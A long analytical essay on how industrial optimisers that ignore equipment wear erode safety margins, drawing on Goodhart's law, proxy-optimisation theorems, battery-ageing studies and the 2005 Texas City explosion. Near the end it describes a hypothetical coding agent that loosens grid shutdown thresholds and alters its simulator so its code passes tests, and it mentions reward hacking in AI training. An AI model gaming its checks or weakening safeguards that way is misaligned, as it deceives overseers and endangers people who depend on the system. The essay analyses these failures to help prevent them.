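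Many models have no equation for equipment wear. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020) note that mathematical models of how a component's remaining useful life changes are rarely available. They simulated an electric motor and calculated the wear on its shaft separately from the motor model. At full voltage, the shaft wore out in about 3.4 seconds, and the controller learned to make it last about nine seconds.

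The controller had 3,000 ten-second simulated runs in which to learn this. A real furnace tube takes years to fail, and plants normally replace tubes before then, so a plant's operating records may contain no failures. A controller that learned only from those records could find plenty of evidence that running hotter raises output, but none that it bursts tubes.

Simulators can also leave out the wear caused by rapid switching. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) trained a controller on a simplified model of a heating network. Switching equipment rapidly did no harm in that model, but on a real plant it would make actuators such as valves and pumps chatter. The controller's designers noticed this and added a penalty for rapid switching, although the results in the simplified model alone gave them no reason to.

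A simulator can pass a demanding accuracy test and still have this gap. The one used for the Darmstadt controller matched measured electricity and gas use to within 5–6% over two days. That is useful evidence about energy, but two days is far too short to check a prediction of wear. (The designers did penalise starts and short running times directly.)

Some objectives penalise a substitute for damage. The objective in *Price Aware Power Split Control in Heterogeneous Battery Storage Systems* (Yin, Tanjavooru and colleagues, 2025) combines electricity cost with penalties for differences in charge and temperature between groups of batteries. Keeping the groups balanced can slow ageing, but two equally hot groups incur no temperature penalty, however fast the heat ages them.

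Scheduling software that plans for maintenance may still ignore how operation affects wear. Wiebe, Cecílio and Misener (2018), in *Data-driven optimization of processes with degrading equipment*, criticise methods that work out the cost of maintenance before deciding how to run the plant. Such methods assume that equipment wears at the same rate however hard the plant runs it. An optimiser using them can choose a good date for a repair but cannot take into account that running the plant more gently would postpone the need for it.

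### A weak pipe with normal readings

Even a model that tracks damage must start from the damage a part already has, which the plant's instruments may not show. *Significant reduction in creep life of P91 steel pipe elbow* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a bend from a power station's main steam pipe. Steel of this type normally has a design life of 100,000 hours, but after 20,000 hours the bend had lost the internal structure that makes the steel strong, apparently because of faulty heat treatment before it entered service. In creep tests, samples from the bend broke almost 100 times sooner than normal P91.

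The steam in the pipe was at about 550 °C and 2.67 megapascals (about 27 times atmospheric pressure). Thermometers and pressure gauges would have given the same readings if the bend had been sound. A hardness test could distinguish the bend from a sound one, because its steel measured about 175 on a scale where normal P91 measures 200–250, but control systems do not monitor hardness.

Zhou and colleagues fitted their own Larson–Miller constant, 33.65, and calculated that the faulty bend would last about another 1,300 years at 550 °C, or six years at 600 °C. The pipe ran at 550 °C, but they based their assessment on the six-year figure because real service is harsher than laboratory tests. An optimiser given the 1,300-year figure would treat running the pipe as causing almost no damage.

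Measurements from other parts made of the same steel are of limited use because batches differ. *Towards robust prediction of material properties for nuclear reactor design* (2024) used 8,005 creep observations, but aimed to predict the life of individual casts of metal from very few tests on each.

### Batteries with and without an ageing cost

Batteries are a useful test case because researchers have measured their ageing more thoroughly than that of most plant equipment. A lithium-ion battery loses capacity each time it charges and discharges (cycle ageing). It also loses capacity with time, faster when it is hot or nearly full (calendar ageing). A battery kept full all weekend in case the price rises therefore ages even when no power flows in or out.

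Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, simulated a 5-megawatt, 5-megawatt-hour battery in Great Britain that earned money by trading electricity and helping to keep the grid's frequency steady. They compared six ways of choosing when to charge and discharge, and ran each until the battery fell to 80% of its original capacity or 20 years had passed.

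| Treatment of ageing | Lifetime revenue | Years to 80% capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | £4.02 million | 13.8 |
| Daily limit on cycles | £4.38 million | 15.2 |
| Simple cost for cycle ageing | £4.92 million | More than 20 |
| Simple cost for cycle and calendar ageing | £4.60 million | More than 20 |
| Detailed cost for cycle ageing | £4.76 million | 16.6 |
| Detailed cost for cycle and calendar ageing | £5.32 million | 18.7 |

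The strategy that ignored ageing earned more at first, so it would have looked best in any early revenue report. But it earned £1.3 million less than the best strategy over the battery's whole life. It averaged about £291,000 a year over that life, 2% more than the best strategy's average of about £285,000, but the battery lasted almost five years less.

The two simple formulas were too cautious. They overstated the cost of using the battery, which kept it healthy for 20 years but reduced what it earned. Adding calendar ageing to the simple formula reduced revenue, while adding it to the detailed one raised revenue by 12%. In this simulation, an inaccurate ageing cost was still better than none, but an accurate one was worth several hundred thousand pounds more.

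The simulation assumed that the optimiser knew future prices perfectly and used only 2024 market data, so the exact revenues are not forecasts. It also did not let the owner replace the battery. If it had, the extra £6,000 or so a year might have paid for earlier replacement, but on these figures, ignoring interest, only if a new battery cost less than about £340,000.

Leaving out ageing also makes operating costs look too low. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) modelled a building that stored energy in both fixed batteries and parked electric cars. When battery wear was left out, operating costs appeared 34% lower in summer and 32% lower in winter. Much of that apparent saving is a cost that comes later, and the car owners, not the building's operator, pay for the wear on the car batteries.

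### When wear is worth buying

Minimising wear would mean never running the plant, so some wear must be worth its cost. At 910 K, the furnace tube loses an extra $8.80 of life an hour. If the hotter setting earns an extra $20 an hour, the company may be right to choose it.

Money available now can also matter more than money later. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, treat a battery's health as a limited stock that the owner uses up. A developer with five years of financing has to earn enough in that time, even if gentle use would make the battery last for 15 years. Similarly, when Xia and colleagues discounted future revenue, the most detailed ageing cost remained the best choice up to a discount rate of about 15% a year, and ignoring ageing became best at 19.9%.

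This is a good argument for wear that somebody has chosen after estimating how quickly a setting causes damage and comparing the cost with the gain. An optimiser with no damage term may select the same setting, but nobody has made that comparison, so the wear is unpriced and would be profitable only by luck.

Wear that a company chooses is safer than wear it doesn't know about, because the company can adjust its maintenance plan. A company that decides to run its tube at 910 K knows to expect failure after about 53,000 hours and can replace the tube well before then. If an optimiser raises the temperature and nobody works out the effect, the inspection date will still be based on a life of 100,000 hours, and the tube may burst years before it is due for inspection.

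Even then, the $8.80 covers only the cost of a new tube, not the cost of a fire or an injury. It can therefore justify using the tube up sooner and replacing it on time, but not running it until it breaks.

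## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

An owner who tells an optimiser to maximise tonnes per hour usually wants something broader, such as a plant that makes money safely for twenty years. Tonnes per hour is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the broader aim, much as a low injury rate stood in for process safety at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion. Tonnes per hour is a reasonable proxy while people run the plant in the usual way, because a plant with leaking pipes and frequent shutdowns can't produce much. Under Goodhart's law, such a proxy tends to become less reliable once somebody starts to optimise it.

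The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The best-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial). Its examples involve wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism has an equivalent in an industrial plant.

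### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measured score is the true value plus a random error, so picking the highest score tends to pick a lucky error as well. Suppose a plant tries many boiler settings for a day each and measures the fuel saved. The true savings have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across settings, and the weather adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A setting that scores 5 points above average can be expected to save only 4 points more than average, because 2² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 80%, of a score's distance from the average is real on average.

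*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems about AI systems that are part of the world they act on, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a statistician can scale the estimate down. That corrects the forecast, but it doesn't change which setting is chosen if every trial was equally noisy, because multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves the same setting on top.

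Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A boiler recovers more heat if it cools its flue gas further, and over the usual range this does not harm the metal. But below the acid dew point, typically between 110 and 150 °C for fuels that contain sulphur, sulphuric acid condenses on the steel and corrodes it. Years of records taken at 170 °C would show no link between flue gas temperature and corrosion.

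Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime. They distinguish it from a model that was only ever approximately right, though both are harder to anticipate than noise. An example of the second kind is a creep formula that overestimated how long power-station steel would last at high temperatures when Abdallah and colleagues fitted it to short tests.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action breaks the link between a measure and the thing it measures. A worn bearing makes its pump shake, which a sensor on the casing detects, so high vibration is a useful sign of damage. An optimiser penalised for vibration can lower the reading by running the pump at a different speed, perhaps a higher one, at which the casing resonates less. The bearing is still as worn as before and may now be wearing faster. Filtering the sensor's signal more heavily would also lower the reading without changing the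 bearing's condition.

Learning from a plant's records can lead to a related mistake. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the cooling valves in a hotel. Its first version trained on a simulator built from the building's own logs. The existing control system opens a valve when a room gets hot, so the logs contain many hot rooms with open valves. For some rooms, the simulator reproduced that association instead of the cooling effect of opening the valve. A controller trained on it could learn to close the valve to cool a room. The team abandoned the simulator and now trains the controller on the recorded sequences of actions and results. So far the controller has only logged its recommendations, without moving any valves.

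Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a contractor paid for each megawatt-hour saved relative to a baseline month can earn more by running the plant wastefully during that month. One defence is to prevent whoever benefits from the measurement from influencing it. Ali and colleagues calculate savings with a separate model that takes no signals from the controller and is trained only on data from days when the old control system ran the building.

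*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects to two of these categories, saying that "adversarial" is too broad and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Plant optimisers give some support to the first objection. A solver that picks setpoints has no aims of its own, so the adversarial category fits the people around it better than the software.

Wear from high throughput doesn't fit neatly into any of the four variants of Goodhart's law. In the crude-unit thought experiment, the extra product was real and nobody tampered with a meter, but the objective didn't account for wear.

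### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission. In its model, the state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* attributes that a person values, and the person's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each of them. Limited resources restrict the feasible states to those with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each attribute. Once this limit binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute *i* cannot fall below a floor, *b*ᵢ. The person gives a machine a proxy utility that counts only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the machine keeps improving the proxy as far as the limits allow.

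Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the proxy omits safety margin and the margin is still above its floor in the final state. The machine could then give up a little margin and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, such as output. The new state would be feasible and score higher on the proxy, so the machine would not have settled at the old one.

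An optimiser can erode safety margins without being designed to, as long as it can exchange a little margin for a little output. Some things a plant's owner values can't be traded this way. Removing a relief valve adds nothing to output, and a clean heat exchanger is both in better condition and better at transferring heat. The attributes at risk are those that the optimiser's settings can trade for output or energy savings, such as the remaining life of a furnace tube or a compressor's distance from surge.

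Ending at the floor may be harmless if the floor is high enough. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it is harmful. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of utility *u*, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than *u*. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough for this. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor for the chosen *u*. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is and whichever attributes the proxy counts. Without compactness, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this result.

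In this model, a plant's constraints act as floors on attributes such as tube life and margin. A furnace limit of 600 °C stops the optimiser from giving up more of either than 600 °C allows. The optimiser settles at that limit, which agrees with the earlier shadow-price calculation. Theorem 1 therefore still applies when constraints are added, and the constraints determine where the plant ends up. An attribute with no constraint falls until it reaches a physical limit.

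### A plant with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website whose utility depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being. This adaptation replaces these with output, energy saving, equipment integrity and safety margin. As in the original, utility is the sum of the four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The plant is run cautiously at first, with output and energy saving at 2 and integrity and margin at 6.78. An optimiser then raises output and energy saving together, and integrity and margin can fall to zero.

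| Output and energy saving (each) | Integrity and margin (each) | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser improves the plant. A manager who reviewed the project when the proxy score had reached 10 would find output up, energy use down and the plant better overall. After that, the score keeps rising while utility falls, and the last 1% of the score comes with a loss of about 12% of utility. Early gains therefore do not show that the proxy is sound. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in the training of AI models, where a high score reflects real quality at first but not later.

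The objective in this example was a good choice when the engineers made it, because output was scarce and integrity was plentiful. One more unit of either added the same utility, but the unit of output used far less of the shared resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this ratio of benefit to resource cost an attribute's sensitivity. Here it is 1 ÷ (2 × the attribute's value), which at the start is 0.25 for output and 0.07 for integrity. The sensitivities are equal when all four attributes equal 5. Beyond that point, integrity and margin should take priority, but the optimiser still pursues the original objective.

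That suggests changing the list as the plant changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep raising utility by repeatedly switching the proxy to the most sensitive attributes, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often the person reviews the proxy. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't measure everything. A refinery that measures a pipe's wall thickness once every several years has this problem.

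Floors are less demanding. If neither integrity nor margin may fall below 4, the same optimiser with the same objective ends at a utility of 19.7, almost the best possible. With both floors at 2, it ends at 17.6, no better than where it began. With a floor of 4 for integrity but none for margin, it ends at 17.0, which is worse than leaving the plant alone, so one missing limit can cancel the benefit of the whole project.

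Neth defines a proxy's "ideal loss" as the gap between the best achievable utility and the utility that optimising the proxy delivers. This is the most that could be gained by finding and optimising the true objective instead. In the example, the loss is 5.9 without floors but only 0.3 with both floors at 4. A plant with well-chosen limits may therefore gain little from an elaborate model of everything its owner values, but it is hard to choose the limits well without such a model.

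Neth also thinks Theorem 2 proves less than it seems to. It shows what would happen if the floors were low, but in a real case they may not be. In one of Neth's examples, optimising one of two valued things still leaves the world better than it started, because the other can't fall very far. Compactness also excludes any case with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in such cases too.

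Neth proposes a more direct test. If the plant currently has more than the minimum of some attribute the proxy omits, and every feasible plant with only the minimum would be worse than today's, then fully optimising the proxy will leave the plant worse than it is now. Engineers can discuss whether they would trade their current plant for one at full production with its margin at the permitted minimum.

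None of these results gives the speed of the decline, which depends on the attribute. Margin can disappear as soon as the plant reaches its new setpoints, within hours or days of the optimiser's calculation, while integrity may take years to reach its floor. Neth's simplest remedy is to stop optimising when things start to get worse. That would work much better for margin than for a slowly creeping tube, whose deterioration may go unnoticed until the next inspection.

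### When is over-optimisation harmless?

Other researchers treat the gap between the proxy and the goal as a random error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of optimising the proxy depends on how likely very large errors are. They distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the error to depend on the goal and defined four possible outcomes of optimising without limit.

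| Outcome | What happens under ever stronger optimisation |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy becomes uninformative, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The boiler trial is a benign case because its errors follow a bell curve. Huge errors are therefore very rare, and about 80% of even an extreme score is real improvement. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge improvement. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which large errors also tend to occur where the true value is low. In that example, the true value shrinks towards zero as the score rises, and it shrinks faster with somewhat lighter tails, so the thickness of the tail alone doesn't determine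 the outcome.

For a plant, the error is the profit on the production report minus the operation's actual value. Metering errors are small and roughly bell-shaped. Leaving an explosion out of the report causes a rare but enormous error, and if the settings with the highest reported profit are also the most likely to cause an explosion, the plant resembles the harmful case. But the theorems describe scores that can rise without limit, and pumps and furnaces have maximum capacities. The results are therefore more useful for deciding which errors deserve attention than for predicting the harm at a particular refinery.

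Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use this work to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that because nobody can specify human preferences exactly, nobody can know the tail of the error distribution or predict the point at which the proxy fails. Industrial plants can find some of these limits by testing, as Honeywell's engineers did to learn where their compressors surge. The argument applies better to slow damage, because plants often discover a tube's breaking point only when the tube breaks.

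### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. Designers often reward a controller for useful intermediate steps so that it learns faster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show how badly this can turn out. An agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step, and then the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

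Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. An agent that always goes straight through to the goal averages about 0.97 per step. If the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, staying there scores 5 per step and completing the cycle scores about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true result is then −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, any intermediate reward above about 1 has the same effect, even though that is only 1% of the reward for reaching the goal.

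In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. An industrial equivalent might be a controller rewarded whenever a batch reactor is hot enough to start a batch. It could keep the reactor hot without ever starting one, using fuel and ageing the vessel.

Marklund and colleagues proved the result only for their own example, but they say such failures are likely when the agent can't often reach the most rewarding states and can stay as long as it likes in a state that is useful only as a step toward others. A refinery that sells product every hour doesn't meet the first condition, so the result applies more to batch processes and plant start-ups than to steady production. If engineers added an estimate of equipment health to the objective, that estimate would be a new proxy and could fail in its own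 ways.

### Is it just bad engineering?

A critic could accept all the mathematics and still deny that plants have an alignment problem. Plant optimisers come with explicit limits, and engineers know most of the physics. In the Darmstadt heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, the building automation system overrides the learned controller with fixed rules whenever temperatures leave the permitted range. According to the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), some constraint layer usually remains even when a learning agent replaces the ordinary controller and a reward replaces the setpoint error. The critic would say that if an optimiser still wears out a furnace tube, the engineers forgot a limit and should add it.

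Engineers do fix such problems without any theory of alignment. Ali and colleagues could have rewarded their hotel controller for using less energy than its target, but they realised that it would then earn a reward for closing the cooling valve while the guests' comfort collapsed. They set that part of the reward to zero. The essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* likewise describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes that people should be able to avoid.

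An economist might call wear an unpriced cost, a diagnosis that is also older than the AI literature. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom with the basic result, published in 1991, that people shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. The paper extends this result to AI. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises its proof as showing that an agent must under-invest in any quality that its evaluation omits. On this view, the remedy is to put a price on wear, such as the $8.80 an hour for tube life at 910 K in the earlier creep example.

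Most of this is right. When engineers know about an omission, the remedy is a price or a limit, and the four-attribute example shows how much a limit can help. But "somebody forgot a limit" explains a failure only after it has happened. Engineers can use Theorem 1 beforehand to look for anything that the optimiser's settings can trade for higher output or lower energy use and that has neither a price nor a floor.

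It also explains why a list of limits that was adequate for human operators may not be enough for software. Operators who keep a furnace at 588 °C out of habit protect the tubes and anything else that heat damages, even where no one has written down a limit. An optimiser removes that unwritten protection as soon as doing so raises its score. A more powerful optimiser with the same objective may therefore leave the plant worse off, which would be surprising if the problem were only a missing line in the specification.

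*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation between a proxy and a goal in past data doesn't show that maximising one will maximise the other, so people need to test a proxy under the optimisation it will guide. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make matters worse. For a plant, such a test means inspecting the equipment after it has run at the optimiser's settings, because ten good years at the operators' settings or six months of fuel savings are only weak evidence that the equipment will hold up.

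The critic's remedy also assumes that engineers can list what needs protecting. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that designers can usually patch any single failure once they identify it, but argue that a very capable agent in a complex environment could fail in too many ways to list in advance. Their example is an imagined coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

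Marklund and colleagues' theorem needs strong assumptions. Its basic form assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is, whereas an engineer who knows that 910 K is bad for a tube can infer that 920 K is worse. They also prove that a suitably limited amount of optimisation can do better than none, even with a poor proxy.

How well the critic's answer works therefore depends on what the optimiser can change. The optimiser in Dake and colleagues' vinyl acetate plant controls six settings, and engineers could work out in an afternoon what each might wear out. There is no such short list to check for an agent that can edit the control software. It may also be able to move the limits themselves, in which case they no longer act as floors.

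## How can decisions that each make sense locally add up to an unsafe plant?

The wear that an optimiser's settings might cause is harder to work out when it occurs in a different unit. A large plant has many units, each with its own controller or department and its own targets, but pipes, power supplies and safeguards connect them. A change that improves one unit's results can make another unit hotter, more corroded or less steady. Engineers call this coupling. Because of coupling, decisions can be locally rational but globally unsafe, with each one sensible by its own measure while together they raise the risk to the whole plant.

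Wear can spread between machines in the same way. *Robust Condition-Based Operations & Maintenance* (Altinpulluk, Fallahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that higher production speeds up wear in some machines, and a worn machine can then speed up wear in its neighbours. A failing gearbox, for example, puts more stress on the shaft and bearings connected to it. Most research on scheduling maintenance from sensor readings looks at one machine at a time, so it misses this effect.

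The cost of a decision can also fall on another department's budget. Altinpulluk and colleagues cite a $5,000 wind-farm bearing whose replacement can cost up to $250,000 in interrupted operation. A maintenance department that counts only its own spending will see the $5,000 figure.

### Two controllers that both improve their scores

Suppose a distillation column supplies a reactor whose temperature should stay below 250 °C. The reactor averages 238 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The column's controller is set to use less steam, and the reactor's is set to make more product, which takes a higher temperature.

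The column's controller saves $300,000 of steam a year by letting the composition of its product vary more, while still meeting the purity target on average. This product feeds the reactor, so the standard deviation of the reactor's temperature rises to 6 °C. Meanwhile, the reactor's controller raises the average temperature to 242 °C, which brings in an extra $400,000 a year.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Time above 250 °C |
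|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 238 °C | 4 °C | 0.13% (12 hours a year) |
| Column's change only | 238 °C | 6 °C | 2.3% (8 days a year) |
| Reactor's change only | 242 °C | 4 °C | 2.3% (8 days a year) |
| Both changes | 242 °C | 6 °C | 9.1% (33 days a year) |

Both controllers have improved their scores and still meet their limits on average, but together they have increased the time above 250 °C nearly 70-fold. An engineer who studied the two changes separately and added up the results would expect about 16 days a year above the limit. The actual figure is twice that, because temperature swings add more time above the limit when the average is already close to it.

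The steam saving also costs the company more than it is worth. With a standard deviation of 6 °C, the reactor would have to average 232 °C to be as safe as it was originally. At $100,000 a degree, that would cost $600,000 a year, which is $300,000 more than the column saves on steam. The column's report would show a gain of $300,000 and the reactor's a loss of $600,000, so a manager who read only those reports would probably blame the reactor.

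When units share a safeguard, changes that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose two units send gas to the same flare, which can burn 100 tonnes an hour. If the power fails, the cooling pumps stop and each unit releases 45 tonnes an hour. One unit then raises its throughput. The other starts heating its column with a hot waste stream that keeps flowing during a power failure. Each change raises that unit's release to 52 tonnes an hour. Either change alone would bring the total to 97 tonnes an hour, which the flare can handle, but both together bring it to 104.

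Either change alone brings the total to 97 tonnes an hour, but both together bring it to 104. If each department's safety review uses the other unit's old figure, both changes will pass. Flow and energy meters will not show the problem until the power fails.

### Pressure towards an unseen boundary

People can produce the same result without any software. Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl happened because the whole organisation had moved steadily towards an accident under pressure to be cost-effective, not because several unrelated failures coincided.

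Jens Rasmussen, who worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured work as happening within three boundaries. The company fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs and constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules.

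Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, so changes in how they work are not random. People soon notice when they approach the financial or workload boundary, because they see a bad budget report or have an exhausting shift. They usually get no such warning near the safety boundary, so work tends to migrate towards it. If somebody crosses it and cannot go back, an accident may follow.

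Having several safeguards helps hide this boundary, because losing one has no immediate visible effect. Suppose a plant has one upset a year and three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. It should have an accident about once in 1,000 years. If two of the safeguards stop working and nobody notices, that rises to about once in ten years. Even then, the plant has a 35% chance of running another ten years without an accident, with a production record that looks as good as before.

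Whether one person's decision is safe also depends on what others have done. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several departments and outside companies. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies brought excess loads, and the ferry carried too many passengers, which all made it less stable. Operations managers had transferred the ship to the Zeebrugge route and put the crew under time pressure. The people making these decisions each saw only their own part, though an investigator could connect them afterwards.

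An optimiser can calculate how far the plant is from a written limit, but not from a limit that nobody wrote down or one that moves when another unit changes, such as the spare capacity of a shared flare.

Rasmussen doubted that wider margins alone would help, because people adapt to them, as drivers have done with anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns can counter the pressure on margins, but only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to find the boundaries and make them visible. He thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer than requiring a large margin that pressure would erode unpredictably.

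This gives some support to the control engineers who want to run plants closer to their limits, provided they first find those limits, as Honeywell did by testing where its customer's compressors surged. In a coupled plant, though, changing a neighbouring unit may invalidate such a test.

### Safety as a control problem

The engineer Nancy Leveson built on Rasmussen's work in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a control problem. In Leveson's account, a system is safe if its controls enforce safety constraints, such as "the reactor must stay below 250 °C even when its feed varies". The controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators. Each acts on its own model of what it controls, which may be a set of equations or a person's understanding.

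An accident happens when these controls fail to enforce a constraint, which can occur without any component breaking. A controller may take a harmful action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon. In the two-unit example, the column's controller affects the reactor's temperature but has no model of the reactor. The reactor's controller has a model that doesn't allow for the increased variation. An analyst using Leveson's method would ask which controller enforces the 250 °C constraint when the feed varies, and would find that none does. A search for parts that might fail could easily miss this.

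Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) also apply the idea of control to safety management, and argue that a useful model has to include people, technology, organisation and information. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that the goals of a system's parts must be sufficiently aligned both with the overall goal and with each other. Saving steam and making more product both serve the company's aim of making a profit, but the two targets conflict at the reactor. A manager who compared each target only with that aim would miss the conflict.

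Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." That applies to a company's safety statistics as much as to a level gauge, and both were misleading at Texas City.

### Texas City, 2005

People made the decisions that led to the accidents at Texas City and Richmond, so the two cases are evidence about conflicting objectives but not about how software behaves.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level gauge covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 48 metres deep, while the control system showed 2.4 metres. The gauge had shown the level falling,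 and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

The liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down to the relief valves, and its weight raised the pressure enough to open them for six minutes. The valves discharged into a drum whose 34-metre stack was open to the air, and liquid shot out of the top. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the drum.

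The operators kept the tower's level high because they knew that a low level could badly damage the furnace that heated the liquid. In 15 of the 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, the level rose beyond the gauge's range. Across those startups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. This habit protected the furnace, but it left the operators without a measurement of how full the tower was.

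Other people's decisions made an overfilled tower more dangerous.

| Decision | Local benefit | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Operators kept the tower's level high during startups | Less risk to the furnace | A usable reading of the level |
| Managers cut the central training department from 28 staff to eight | Lower staff costs | Practice in handling startups and upsets |
| A manager left the unit out of a new flare line in 2002 | $150,000 saved by using a smaller pipe | A flare to burn released vapour safely |
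| Managers narrowed an environmental project as its estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million | Compliance with a benzene limit at lower cost | The project's longer-term aim of removing open stacks |
| The refinery placed trailers near the unit | Office space for contractors | Distance between people and the hazard |

Each of these decisions could look reasonable to someone who assumed the other protections were working. Poor training matters less if a flare burns whatever escapes, and an open stack matters less if nobody ever overfills the tower.

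The pressure to cut costs came from the top of the company. BP acquired the Texas City refinery through its merger with Amoco and in 1999 told its business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25%. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000. In late 2004, BP's refining leaders called for another 25% cut in the following year's budget. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the cut restored, although the refinery had just made a profit of over $1 billion, more than any other BP refinery.

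The people who made a saving often didn't have to deal with its consequences. Consultants who studied the refinery's safety culture shortly before the explosion noted that injuries counted against managers during their time in the job, while the results of postponing maintenance might appear later, "on someone else's watch". The refinery had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. A manager's time in the job can act like an optimiser's planning horizon, because a leak that takes five years to develop will probably be a successor's problem.

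BP judged safety mainly by how often workers got hurt. The refinery's bonus scheme gave cost a weight of 50% and safety 10%. For 2003–2004, the only safety measure in the scheme was the rate of recordable injuries. When BP calculated its injury rate, it counted a death the same as any other injury.

The injury rate is the kind of proxy Goodhart's law describes. It mostly reflects frequent accidents such as falls, which are a poor guide to whether a tower might overflow. BP cut injury rates at Texas City by 70%, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

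Over the same period, the share of process-safety actions that staff closed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible for process safety said this share had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Senior executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because the injury rate had improved. The federal workplace regulator, OSHA, also concentrated on sites with high injury rates, so its inspections were unlikely to correct BP's mistake.

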